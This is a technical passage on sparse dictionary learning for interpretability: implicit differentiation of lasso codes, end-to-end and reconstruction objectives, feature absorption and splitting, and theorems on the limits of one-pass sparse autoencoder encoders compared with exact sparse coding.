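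They also showed that kinks are the only obstacle for the lasso when the entries of the dictionary come from a continuous probability distribution. With probability one, the implicit function theorem then applies at every penalty weight that is not a kink. The key step is proving that, between kinks, every inactive atom is strictly below the limit $\lambda_1$, so the soft threshold is smooth there. The theorem concerns the derivative with respect to the penalty weight, and learned atoms are not random draws. However, the same strict inequality also keeps the support fixed when the dictionary changes slightly.

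A solver never converges perfectly, so Blondel and colleagues bound the resulting error in the derivative by a constant times the error in the code. The constant grows as the linear system approaches singularity, in the worst case with the inverse square of the smallest singular value of its matrix, so nearly parallel atoms can again cause the largest errors. The bound requires smooth optimality conditions, which for the lasso means that the approximate code must already have the right support. Finding the support therefore matters more for the gradient than computing the last decimal places of the weights. With $x = (1, 0.06)$ in the two-atom example, the exact code is $(0.8925, 0.0125)$. A solver that stops at $(0.9, 0)$ is off by only about 0.015, but the formula then gives the second weight a slope of 0 instead of 1.25.

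The implicit function theorem does not apply at the kinks. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2021) extends it to functions that have kinks. The paper replaces the single derivative at a kink with a set of admissible ones, called a conservative Jacobian. By definition, every member of the set gives the correct rate of change at almost every point along any reasonable path. Conservative Jacobians obey the ordinary chain rule, so they are compatible with backpropagation.

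At a kink of the lasso, some inactive atom lies exactly at the limit $\lambda_1$, and the soft threshold may take any slope $q$ between 0 and 1 for that atom. In the two-atom example at $t = 0.05$, the slope of the second weight is $0.8q/(1 - 0.36q)$. Setting $q = 0$ gives 0, the slope just below the kink, and $q = 1$ gives 1.25, the slope just above it. An intermediate value of $q = 0.5$ gives about 0.49. The formula of Mairal and colleagues uses only atoms with non-zero weight, which amounts to choosing $q = 0$.

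Bolte and colleagues differentiate the lasso solution only with respect to the penalty weight, but their general theorem also covers derivatives with respect to the dictionary. The theorem requires the linear system to be invertible for every admissible choice of slopes, which a positive $\lambda_2$ ensures. For the lasso itself, where $\lambda_2 = 0$, the system is invertible if the atoms whose absolute correlation with the residual equals $\lambda_1$, including any inactive ones, are linearly independent.

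Their theory also provides the convergence result that Mairal and colleagues lacked. It applies to finite data sets, so the data need not have a probability density. If the step sizes shrink suitably and the parameters stay bounded, then for almost every starting point the loss converges, and the parameters can settle only where some weighted average of nearby gradients is zero. The theorem assumes plain gradient steps, without the projection that keeps atoms within their length limit, so it does not quite cover the usual dictionary training algorithm.

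Implicit differentiation can fail badly when the invertibility condition does not hold. Bolte and colleagues demonstrate this by maximizing a simple quadratic function, rewritten so that one of its factors is the solution of an inner problem, the minimum of $\|s - F(u)\|^4$ over $s$. The solution is $s = F(u)$, but a fourth power is so flat at its minimum that the linear system there is singular. Gradient ascent on the original function behaves normally, but implicit differentiation of the rewritten one produces a path resembling the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos. In a second demonstration, the inner solution jumps from one corner of a box to another as the parameters cross a line, and gradient descent cycles forever through non-optimal points. They constructed both problems to fail, but a lasso with two identical atoms has the same defect as the second, since the slightest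 rotation of one atom can move the entire weight from one to the other.

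## Which training objectives need the implicit derivative

When the outer loss is the same function as the inner loss, the derivative of the code drops out of the dictionary's gradient. This is the case in ordinary dictionary learning, which therefore needs exact codes but no implicit differentiation. Almost any other outer loss requires the derivative, even one that differs only by leaving out the sparsity penalty. However, a correct gradient only helps optimize the chosen objective, and the lasso objective favours the wrong dictionary for some kinds of concept.

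### Danskin's theorem

Let $F(z, D)$ be the lasso objective for one input and $\ell(D) = \min_z F(z, D)$ its value at the exact code. Changing $D$ affects $\ell$ directly, and also indirectly because the code moves. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, states that the movement of the code has no first-order effect if the minimizer is unique. The gradient is then

$$\nabla \ell(D) = -(x - Dz^*)\,z^{*\top},$$

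which treats the code as a constant.

The proof is short. Suppose the dictionary changes by $E$. The new minimum cannot exceed the value that the old code gives with the new dictionary, and the old minimum cannot exceed the value that the new code gives with the old dictionary. Together these facts give

$$F(z^*_{\text{new}}, D+E) - F(z^*_{\text{new}}, D) \;\le\; \ell(D+E) - \ell(D) \;\le\; F(z^*_{\text{old}}, D+E) - F(z^*_{\text{old}}, D).$$

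Each bound comes from changing the dictionary while holding a code fixed. As $E$ shrinks, the new code approaches the old one, so both bounds approach the same derivative.

This argument doesn't require differentiating the code, so it holds despite the kinks in the lasso solution. Malézieux and colleagues point out that the theorem applies even though the inner problem is not smooth. In their work on online learning, Mairal and colleagues proved that $\ell$ is continuously differentiable for every input, provided the active atoms stay bounded away from linear dependence. With a general outer loss, only the average over inputs is smooth. The code must be unique, however. If two atoms are identical, the formula gives a different gradient for each way of splitting the weight between them, and $\ell$ has a corner.

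The general gradient formula gives the same result. At an exact code, the derivative of the inner loss with respect to every active weight is zero, so $g = 0$ and the adjoint vector $\beta$ is zero too. Alternating minimization, which ignores how the codes change with the dictionary, therefore follows the true gradient of the lasso objective. If the solver stops early, the gradient used by alternating minimization is no longer exact, but Malézieux and colleagues bound its error by a constant times the error in the code.

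### Leaving the penalty out of the outer loss

A researcher might compute lasso codes but evaluate the dictionary by squared reconstruction error alone, reasoning that the penalty only serves to make the codes sparse. The penalty does not contain $D$, so with the code held constant, the gradient is $-(x - Dz)z^\top$ with or without it. This is the gradient of the lasso objective, not of the reconstruction error, which also depends on $D$ through the code. Alternating between lasso codes and least-squares dictionary updates therefore minimizes the lasso objective, even if the researcher meant to minimize reconstruction error alone.

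The difference is large in the two-atom example, where $x = (1, 0.5)$, both weights are 0.5625 and the residual is $(0.1, 0.05)$. Treating the code as constant gives each atom the gradient $(-0.05625, -0.028125)$. For the reconstruction error, $g = (-0.1, -0.1)$ and $\beta = (-0.0625, -0.0625)$, and adding the implicit term reduces each atom's gradient to $(-0.00625, -0.003125)$, one ninth of its former size. Changing $d_1$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.001)$ lowers the lasso objective by 0.0000281 but the squared error by only 0.0000031, which matches the two gradients.

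To see why, set $\lambda_2 = 0$ and let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the active atoms. The outer gradient is $g = -D_\Lambda^\top r$, where $r = x - Dz$, so $D\beta = -Pr$. Adding the direct and implicit terms gives

$$-rz^\top + Prz^\top + r\beta^\top = -(I - P)\,r z^\top + r\beta^\top .$$

The implicit term cancels the part of the direct term that comes from the residual in the span of the active atoms. That part of the residual exists only because the penalty shrinks the weights. Moving the atoms within their span cannot help the solver fit $x$ better, though it can slightly change the amount of shrinkage, which $r\beta^\top$ accounts for. The part of the residual orthogonal to the active atoms remains in the direct term, and it is error that no weights on those atoms could remove. If the example had a third dimension, with $x = (1, 0.5, 0.2)$ and zeros in the atoms'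 third entries, the code would be the same. The third entry of each atom's gradient would be $-0.1125$ with the code held constant and $-0.125$ with the implicit term included.

Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, compared the reconstruction-only and lasso objectives by backpropagating through unrolled ISTA steps. As the number of steps grows, the reconstruction-only gradient does not converge to the lasso gradient. The gap is at most of order $\lambda_1\sqrt{s}$ times a bound on the derivative of the code, where $s$ is the number of active atoms. They argue that this bias helps recover the dictionary that generated the data. Their bound on the lasso gradient's error, relative to the direction toward the true dictionary, contains a $\lambda_1\sqrt{s}$ term that the reconstruction-only bound lacks.

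The two-atom example supports the argument, although a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. The input equals $0.625d_1 + 0.625d_2$, so if these atoms generated the data, the dictionary is correct and the ideal gradient is zero. The reconstruction-only gradient is one-ninth the size of the lasso gradient. More generally, at the true dictionary and with the correct support, the lasso gradient shrinks in proportion to $\lambda_1$ and the reconstruction-only gradient in proportion to $\lambda_1^2$. The advantage can therefore disappear when the penalty is large. For example, if the input $0.625d_1 - 0.625d_2$ is equally common, the two average gradients turn the atoms away from each other at exactly the same rate when $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. At $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, the reconstruction-only rate is one-nineteenth of the lasso rate.

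In a simulation with 1,500 atoms in 1,000 dimensions and 20 active at a time, Tolooshams and Ba found that reconstruction-only training came closer to the true dictionary than a standard lasso-based program. Some error remained until they removed the shrinkage by letting the penalty decay over the solver's steps.

They also trained dictionaries to remove noise from photographs. The codes come from the noisy image, but training uses the clean image as the target, so Danskin's theorem does not apply. At all four penalty weights, backpropagating through the codes gave results 0.4 to 0.6 decibels better than treating them as constant. The best scores were 25.63 decibels with backpropagation through the codes and 25.25 without it. The gain is modest and comes from unrolled rather than implicit gradients, but it shows that the omitted term matters for a practical task.

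### Training on the network's output

Interpretability researchers often care less about reconstructing an activation than about preserving its effect on the network's output. In end-to-end training, they replace the activation with its reconstruction $\hat{x} = Dz$, run the rest of the network, and penalize the change in output, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered predictions.

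With exact codes, this objective needs the implicit derivative. Let $u$ be the gradient of the outer loss with respect to $\hat{x}$. Holding the code constant gives the dictionary gradient $uz^\top$, whereas the full gradient with $\lambda_2 = 0$ is

$$(I - P)\,uz^\top + r\beta^\top, \qquad \beta_\Lambda = (D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda)^{-1}D_\Lambda^\top u .$$

The cancellation is the same as for squared error, where $u = -r$. Suppose moving the reconstruction slightly along an active atom would improve the network's response. An alternating method would change the atoms to produce that movement, but the solver would then undo most of it because its objective is to fit the original activation.

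An SAE avoids this problem because backpropagation trains its encoder on the same output loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs this way on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They were concerned that ordinary SAEs use capacity on directions that help reconstruct activations but hardly affect the network's predictions. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69.4 active features per input to keep the increase in the network's loss to about 0.145, while an SAE trained on KL divergence and sparsity needed 27.5.

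However, the network can match the original output while computing it differently. The KL-only SAEs reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately, and two training runs with different random seeds found quite different features. Adding a penalty on reconstruction errors at later layers largely fixed both problems and still needed only 36.8 active features, with a slightly smaller increase in loss. With exact lasso codes, the inner problem would limit this freedom, since every code would have to fit the original activation as well as the dictionary and penalty allow, but training could still choose atoms that leave some directions unrepresented.

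The KL objective also works with other encoders. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pairs it with a TopK encoder, which needs no sparsity penalty.

End-to-end training may be needed only in a short final stage. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the altered and the original network. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20. Other small corrections, such as low-rank adapters, gave overlapping gains, and Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct. If the same is true of exact codes, researchers could use Danskin's simple gradient for most of training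 and compute implicit derivatives only in the final stage.

Matching the network's output more closely did not consistently give better features. In Karvonen's tests, ReLU SAEs improved at predicting known concepts from single features and at changing one attribute of a city without changing others, but they got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

### Labelled concepts and interventions

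Task-driven dictionary learning suits labelled concepts and was originally trained with exact codes. Its outer loss, such as a classifier's error, depends on the dictionary only through the code, so treating the code as constant would leave the dictionary untrained.

Labels can also constrain the atoms directly. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes feature anchoring, which computes the mean activation of each labelled class and penalizes the distance between chosen SAE directions and these means. With 30 anchors on embeddings of ImageNet photographs, the average match between class means and the closest learned direction rose from 0.52 to 0.85 for a TopK SAE. The evaluation used the same kind of class means as the training, so it measures agreement with the labels more than discovery of the network's own features. The part of the penalty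 that acts on atoms would need no implicit derivative with exact codes, because it depends on $D$ and not on $z$.

Interventions likewise may or may not depend on the code. Adding a fixed multiple of $d_j$ to an activation does not, so ordinary backpropagation through the network gives the atom's gradient. Removing the feature by subtracting $z_jd_j$ depends on the code and, through competition, on every active atom, so training on that loss needs the implicit derivative. Karvonen uses interventions to test finished SAEs, not to train them. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) do the same in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they steer a language model towards naming months or weekdays.

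The table gives the dictionary gradient for exact lasso codes with $\lambda_2 = 0$. In each row, $\beta$ is the adjoint vector for that loss.

| Outer loss | Dictionary gradient | Implicit derivative needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso objective | $-rz^\top$ | No |
| Squared error without the penalty | $-(I-P)rz^\top + r\beta^\top$ | Yes |
| Change in network output | $(I-P)uz^\top + r\beta^\top$ | Yes |
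| Classifier error on the code | $-D\beta z^\top + r\beta^\top$ | Yes, for the whole gradient |
| Distance between atoms and class means | Derivative of the distance | No |
| Effect of adding a fixed multiple of an atom | Derivative through the network | No |

### When the best dictionary is the wrong one

Exact inference finds the best code for a given dictionary, but the dictionary with the lowest lasso objective need not contain one atom per concept. When $\lambda_1$ is small, the objective is roughly $\lambda_1$ times the smallest sum of absolute weights among codes that reproduce the input. Training therefore favours atoms that keep this sum small on common inputs, even if they mix concepts.

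Suppose the general concept "dog" and the specific concept "husky" have perpendicular unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Every husky is a dog, so the activation is $v_1 + v_2$ for a husky and $v_1$ for a dog of another breed. The true dictionary is $\{v_1, v_2\}$, and a mixed dictionary replaces $v_2$ with the normalized sum $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt2$. At $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, both give a lasso objective of 0.095 for a dog of another breed. For a husky, the true dictionary gives 0.190 and the mixed one 0.136. The mixed dictionary therefore has a lower average objective however common huskies are. Its exact code for a husky uses only the mixed atom, so the "dog" atom is inactive for some dogs.

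Interpretability researchers call this failure feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role. In this example the solver is exact and the objective alone causes the absorption, although it is often attributed to SAEs. Absorption can occur even when the concepts differ in strength. For small penalties, the mixed dictionary is better whenever the "husky" component is less than about 1.4 times as strong as the "dog" component, although the "dog" atom keeps some weight if the two strengths differ.

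Dalili and Mahdavi prove a related result about splitting for concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which some language models arrange in a circle. A set of perpendicular atoms, one per dimension, can represent every point of such a concept, but adding any other unit-length atom in the same subspace strictly lowers the average lasso objective.

The cause is again the sum of absolute weights. With two perpendicular atoms and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, a unit activation halfway between them has an objective of 0.131. With an additional atom pointing straight at it, the objective falls to 0.095. In general, if the new atom has coordinates $c$ in terms of the perpendicular ones, the average improvement is at least

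$$\frac{\lambda_1^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1 - 1\big)^2 \Pr(\mathcal{U}_c),$$

where $\mathcal{U}_c$ is the set of activations that use every perpendicular atom, with signs matching those of $c$. The quantity $\|c\|_1$ exceeds one for every unit vector that is not itself one of the perpendicular atoms or its negative.

The proof optimizes the code separately for each input, so better inference cannot remove this preference. But it covers only a narrow setting, in which a single concept is active, its activations are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$ in $d \ge 2$ dimensions, and $\lambda_1$ is below $t/\sqrt{d}$. The result also ignores that in a dictionary of fixed size, an atom used for one concept is unavailable for another. Dalili and Mahdavi do show that if the spare atoms are duplicates, rotating one by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the objective.

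The result does not cover TopK, where splitting has a different cause. If a concept has more dimensions than the number of atoms allowed to be active, accurate reconstruction requires many dictionary atoms. For a circle with one active atom, the number required grows at least in inverse proportion to the permitted error. The proposed remedy for both cases is to change the objective by grouping atoms into subspaces and limiting the number of active groups. In the single-concept setting, every global optimum of the new objective assigns the whole concept to one group.

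The theorems in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* concern one-pass encoders trained on reconstruction error. The paper replaces the true loss with an approximation in which only one concept is present at a time. It shows that this approximate loss can be zero even when none of the learned directions matches a true feature, because a dictionary with spare atoms can reconstruct each concept in too many ways. It also proves that there are many points with positive loss where one unit responds to several concepts and changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss without changing which concepts activate each unit. When concepts are hierarchical, these points can include patterns that produce absorption.

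These results only partly carry over to exact codes. The $\ell_1$ penalty breaks many of the ties between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, but it can select an absorbing dictionary, as the husky example shows. Exact inference also removes some of the traps. In the paper's simplest case, one unit responds to two perpendicular concepts and the second unit is dead. With exact signed lasso codes at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and unit-length atoms, the second atom would become active for at least one of the concepts, and so receive a gradient, unless it was parallel to the first.

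Even for SAEs, the approximation holds only at extreme sparsity. If each of $n$ concepts is present with probability at most $q$, the error bound is $n^2q^2$ times the largest squared reconstruction error. The bound is informative only when $nq$ is well below one, which means most activations contain no concept. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 concepts, each present 1% of the time, so $nq$ is 10 and an activation contains about ten concepts on average.

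## What a one-pass encoder can and cannot compute

For a given dictionary, a solver can find codes that no one-pass encoder can, because it accounts for what the other active atoms already represent. The size of this advantage depends on how strongly the atoms overlap, how many are active at once and whether the dictionary is correct. But there is a serious argument that one-pass encoders are closer to what the network can read.

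### A false activation

Take the same two atoms as before, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and an input equal to the first atom, $x = (1, 0)$. The exact lasso code is $(0.9, 0)$. A tied one-pass encoder, which uses the atoms themselves as its weights, computes

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(D^\top x - 0.1) = (1 - 0.1,\ 0.6 - 0.1) = (0.9,\ 0.5).$$

The first weight is right. The second is a false activation, which arises only because the two atoms have an inner product of 0.6.

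A solver starts with the same mistake. With $L = 1.6$, the first ISTA step from zero gives $(0.5625, 0.3125)$, which is the encoder's output divided by 1.6. Later steps compare the atoms with the residual instead of with $x$. The first atom now accounts for most of the input, so little remains to support the second. The second atom's weight falls to 0.219, 0.148 and 0.096 over the next three steps and reaches exactly zero at the eighth step. This effect, in which one atom weakens the evidence for another by accounting for the same part of the input, is called explaining away.

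Raising the encoder's threshold removes the false activation but causes misses. To keep the second feature off at $x = (1, 0)$, the threshold must be at least 0.6. The encoder then misses the second atom when it is present alone at strength 0.5. The exact codes for these two inputs are $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$, so the solver activates only the correct atom in each case.

An SAE has another remedy, because its encoder weights can differ from the atoms. The weights $(0, 1.25)$ for the second feature have an inner product of 0 with $d_1$ and 1 with $d_2$, so $d_1$ no longer affects that feature's activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same idea with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". Such weights exist for every atom only if the atoms are linearly independent, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary.

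If we add a third atom, $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the weights $(0, 1.25)$ respond to it exactly as strongly as to $d_2$. No other weights respond positively to $d_2$ alone, because $d_2 = 1.2d_1 + d_3$, so a positive inner product with $d_2$ requires a positive one with $d_1$ or $d_3$. A threshold can remove the unwanted responses only if the atoms appear at similar strengths. Even when only one atom is present at a time, the weakest appearance of $d_2$ must be more than 45% as strong as the strongest appearance of the other two. In the same single-atom case, the lasso finds the right atom whenever its strength is above 0.1.

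### The amortization gap theorem

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this kind of failure is general. The encoder is linear-nonlinear, meaning one matrix followed by a fixed nonlinearity. The inputs are $x = Dz$ for every code $z$ with at most $k \ge 2$ active atoms. $D$ has more atoms than dimensions ($p > m$) but preserves enough information for a nonlinear method to recover every code, up to sign. Under these assumptions, the encoder must have a non-zero amortization gap.

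The proof is by contradiction. Let $w_i$ be the weights for feature $i$ in a ReLU encoder without biases. If only atom $i$ is active, with weight 1, a correct output requires $w_i^\top d_i = 1$. If only atom $j$ is active, feature $i$ must stay off, so $w_i^\top d_j \le 0$. If both are active with weight 1, the correct output for feature $i$ is still 1, but the encoder computes $1 + w_i^\top d_j$, so $w_i^\top d_j$ must be exactly zero. Applying this to every pair shows that $W_e D$ is the $p \times p$ identity matrix, which has rank $p$. But $W_e D$ maps through only $m$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $m$, which is less than $p$.

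O'Neill and colleagues state that the theorem also holds with biases but do not prove it. The extension is simple when the weights vary, because a feature whose output always equals the true weight must then have a bias of zero, and the original proof applies. Essentially the same argument covers JumpReLU and TopK, since both leave the surviving values unchanged.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, which is a demanding standard. Earlier work showed that one-pass encoders can recover most codes approximately when the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that such results do not conflict with theirs. The lasso also fails to meet the standard when $\lambda_1$ is positive, because it shrinks every weight. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights among codes that reproduce $x$ exactly does meet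 it, and this is the limit of the lasso as $\lambda_1$ goes to zero. The theorem does not give the size of the gap between one-pass encoders and sparse coding, but in the main simulation by O'Neill and colleagues, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than an SAE.

### Overlapping atoms and the exact posterior

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for noisy data. In its model, each atom is present or absent independently of the others, and the input $x$ is the sum of the atoms present plus Gaussian noise of unit variance. The ideal output for feature $i$ is then the posterior probability that atom $i$ is present given $x$.

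If atom $i$ is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, then no weights $w$, bias $b$ and scalar function $f$ make $f(w^\top x + b)$ equal this probability for every $x$. Because this holds for any $f$, a better activation function cannot remove the limitation, which comes from reducing the input to a single projection.

A function of $w^\top x$ changes only when $x$ moves along $w$, so its gradient is always parallel to $w$. With two atoms, the log-odds that the first is present have the gradient

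$$d_1 + \big[\rho(a_2 - d_1^\top d_2) - \rho(a_2)\big]\, d_2, \qquad a_2 = \log\frac{\pi_2}{1 - \pi_2} + d_2^\top x - \tfrac12\|d_2\|^2,$$

where $\rho(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ and $\pi_2$ is the prior probability of the second atom. The bracket varies with $x$, so the gradient changes direction and cannot stay parallel to any fixed $w$.

How far the gradient turns depends on the noise. With unit noise and the two example atoms, it turns by at most about 7 degrees, so a single projection could come close. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it turns by 63 degrees, from the direction of $d_1$ to that of $d_1 - d_2 = (0.4, -0.8)$. It points along $d_1 - d_2$ for inputs that either atom could explain, where only the difference between the atoms is informative.

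Exact lasso codes behave in a similar way, even though the lasso does not compute posterior probabilities. For inputs near $(1, 0)$, the first weight changes only along $(1, 0)$. Once the second atom is active, that weight changes along $(1, -0.75)$. Therefore, no function of a single projection can reproduce the lasso code.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate explaining away with an example in which rain wets both the roof and the lawn, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. When the lawn is wet and the roof measurement is halfway between dry and wet, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 0.29. If the roof is fully wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.96 and that of the sprinkler falls to 0.03, although the lawn is no drier. For the sprinkler, the best single-projection encoder they could fit gives 0.14 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, while BeFOND, their method based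 on iterative variational inference, gives 0.23 and 0.02. BeFOND also outscored the SAEs they tested on language-model activations.

The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and gated SAEs whose two encoder paths share weights. BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs select the largest activations across a batch during training, but the result also covers them if they use a fixed threshold after training. All of these SAEs compute each feature from one projection of the input.

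The result does not cover TopK, because whether a feature survives depends on all the other pre-activations. However, TopK only ranks features, which is not enough for explaining away. For example, suppose the two example atoms are placed in three dimensions with a perpendicular atom $e = (0, 0, 1)$, and $x = d_1 + 0.5e$. The inner products of $x$ with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $e$ are 1, 0.6 and 0.5, so a tied TopK encoder with $k = 2$ keeps $d_1$ and $d_2$ and drops $e$, even though $x$ was built from $d_1$ and $e$. The exact lasso code at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ is $(0.9, 0, 0.4)$, which selects the correct two atoms.

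Vafaii and colleagues also prove that BeFOND's inference, run to convergence with the correct prior, is closer to the exact posterior on average than any single-projection encoder. For atoms of equal length, a length below two noise standard deviations is enough to guarantee this. With longer atoms, the variational objective can have several local minima, one for each competing explanation, a problem the lasso does not have at any noise level. In the low-noise example above, the atoms are ten standard deviations long and the guarantee does not apply, even though this is where a single projection does worst.

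### When exact inference recovers the code

The standard guarantee for exact inference relies on the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property at order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1 - \delta_s)\|h\|_2^2 \le \|Dh\|_2^2 \le (1 + \delta_s)\|h\|_2^2$$

for every $h$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In other words, the dictionary approximately preserves the length of sparse vectors. A small $\delta_{2k}$ therefore keeps the activation vectors of different codes with $k$ active atoms apart.

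*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a result of Candès that if $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$, minimizing the sum of absolute weights recovers every code with $k$ active atoms. Recovery is exact if there is no noise, and otherwise the error is proportional to the noise. The guarantee holds for all combinations of atoms, including those that never occur in training data.

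For unit-length atoms and $k = 1$, the condition means that the inner product of any two atoms is below 0.414 in absolute value. The pair $d_1$ and $d_2$ violates it, yet the lasso still gave the right support, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

When atoms overlap strongly, even an exact solver with the correct dictionary can activate an absent atom. Suppose two perpendicular atoms are both present with weight 1, and a third, absent atom has an inner product of 0.6 with each. At $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the exact code is $(0.857, 0.857, 0.071)$, which gives the absent atom a small weight. A tied ReLU encoder with the same threshold gives $(0.9, 0.9, 1.1)$, so the absent atom gets the largest weight.

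Random atoms satisfy the condition with high probability if the dimension is large enough relative to the sparsity, but the directions in a language model are not random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. It is also hard to check whether a learned dictionary satisfies the condition. Even the weaker condition that every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent is typically intractable to verify, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out.

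All of this assumes that the dictionary is correct. If an atom mixes "dog" and "husky", even a perfect solver will return weights on the mixture. Recovering the dictionary is a separate problem, and reconstruction alone cannot solve it. For any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $DM$ with codes $M^{-1}z$ gives the same reconstruction as $D$ with codes $z$. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}z$ usually has many non-zero entries.

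Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that sufficiently sparse and varied codes determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms. But these results do not guarantee that training will find that dictionary, because the lasso objective is not convex in the code and dictionary together, and the true dictionary might not minimize the objective.

Uniqueness is harder to define when the size of the dictionary can also vary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) explains its main theorem by analogy with vocabularies. If a vocabulary has one word fewer but can still describe every situation perfectly, some situation must take twice as many words to describe. This limits how far a dictionary can shrink without making some codes much longer. It does not rule out larger dictionaries, which can lower the lasso objective by splitting concepts.

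### How many dimensions each method needs

A one-pass encoder cannot be exact, but it can be approximately right if there are enough dimensions. Garg and colleagues bound the number of dimensions that linear probes need to recover every weight to within an error $\epsilon$, for every code with $k$ active atoms and weights between −1 and 1. They need at least of the order of $\tfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\tfrac{p}{k}$ dimensions, and $k^2\log p$ is enough. A nonlinear method needs only about $k\log\tfrac{p}{k}$.

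The $k^2$ comes from interference between active atoms. A probe for one atom also picks up a little of every other active atom, and in the worst case all $k$ contributions have the same sign and add up, so each must be below about $\epsilon/k$. Inner products between random directions shrink only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ has to grow as $k^2$. Garg and colleagues also prove that the near-quadratic growth remains after adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU, even if the encoder only has to detect whether each feature is present.

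The earlier estimates by Barin-Pacela and colleagues for a million concepts with 100 active come from these formulas. The nonlinear formula gives $100\ln(10^4) \approx 920$ dimensions, and Garg's lower bound gives $\tfrac{100^2}{\ln 100}\ln(10^4) = 20{,}000$. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions given by the nonlinear formula, which suggests about 1,840 here, still well within a typical layer's 4,096.

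The figure of 20,000 concerns the worst case, however. Vompa shows that for random atoms and any fixed set of active ones, the simple encoder $D^\top x$ keeps every error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if there is no noise and

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2p}{\delta} .$$

This bound grows linearly in $k$, like the requirement for nonlinear recovery, but its constant is large. For the same million concepts, an error below 0.5 and a probability of 99%, the bound is about 15,300 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for the worst case needs about 2.6 million dimensions when its constants are included.

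Both bounds allow no large errors among a million features, which may be stricter than researchers need. The table estimates how many errors the simple encoder makes with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active atoms in random directions. The estimates assume that the interference is normally distributed, an approximation that Vompa found accurate when failures are rare.

| Weights of the active atoms | Threshold | Expected false activations | Expected misses |
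|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.5 | 690 | Fewer than 1 |
| All equal to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 43 |

One pass is therefore nearly enough when all the active features are equally strong. When strengths vary, a threshold high enough to prevent false activations also removes most of the weaker features. Exact inference can improve most on a one-pass encoder for these weak features and for atoms that overlap more than random ones do.

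### What the network itself can read

Interpretability researchers want to find the features that a network uses, but the network contains no lasso solver. Each layer mostly applies linear maps and simple nonlinearities. Elhage and colleagues (2022), quoted by Garg and colleagues, wrote that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step. O'Neill and colleagues trace the use of simple encoders to Bricken and colleagues (2023), who were concerned that more powerful methods might extract features the transformer does not use. If a feature can be recovered only after a hundred solver steps, the next layer may be unable to respond to it specifically.

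A neuron that reads the activation along $d_2$ receives an input of 0.6 even when only $d_1$ is present. The one-pass code's false activation therefore correctly describes that neuron's input, even though it misidentifies which atoms produced the activation.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-pass encoder is too restrictive, because activations come from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They also found that an encoder with a hidden layer gave more interpretable features on GPT-2 than a standard SAE. But a feature can be easy to interpret even if the network doesn't use it, so this only partly answers the concern.

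Vompa replies that a network has many layers. Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers can implement LISTA-type iterative decoding, so several layers together could read features that no single layer can. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative. Garg and colleagues add that a layer has far fewer neurons than there are features, so it cannot read out each feature separately.

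A one-pass encoder also gives each feature a fixed detector that can be inspected. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this detector is one weight vector and a threshold, which stay the same when other features are added to the dictionary or removed from it. An exact code, by contrast, depends on the whole dictionary. For example, removing $d_1$ raises the coefficient of $d_2$ at $x = (1, 0)$ from 0 to 0.5. The closed form for an exact code also gives each active feature a weight vector, but that vector applies only to inputs whose codes have the same support and signs.

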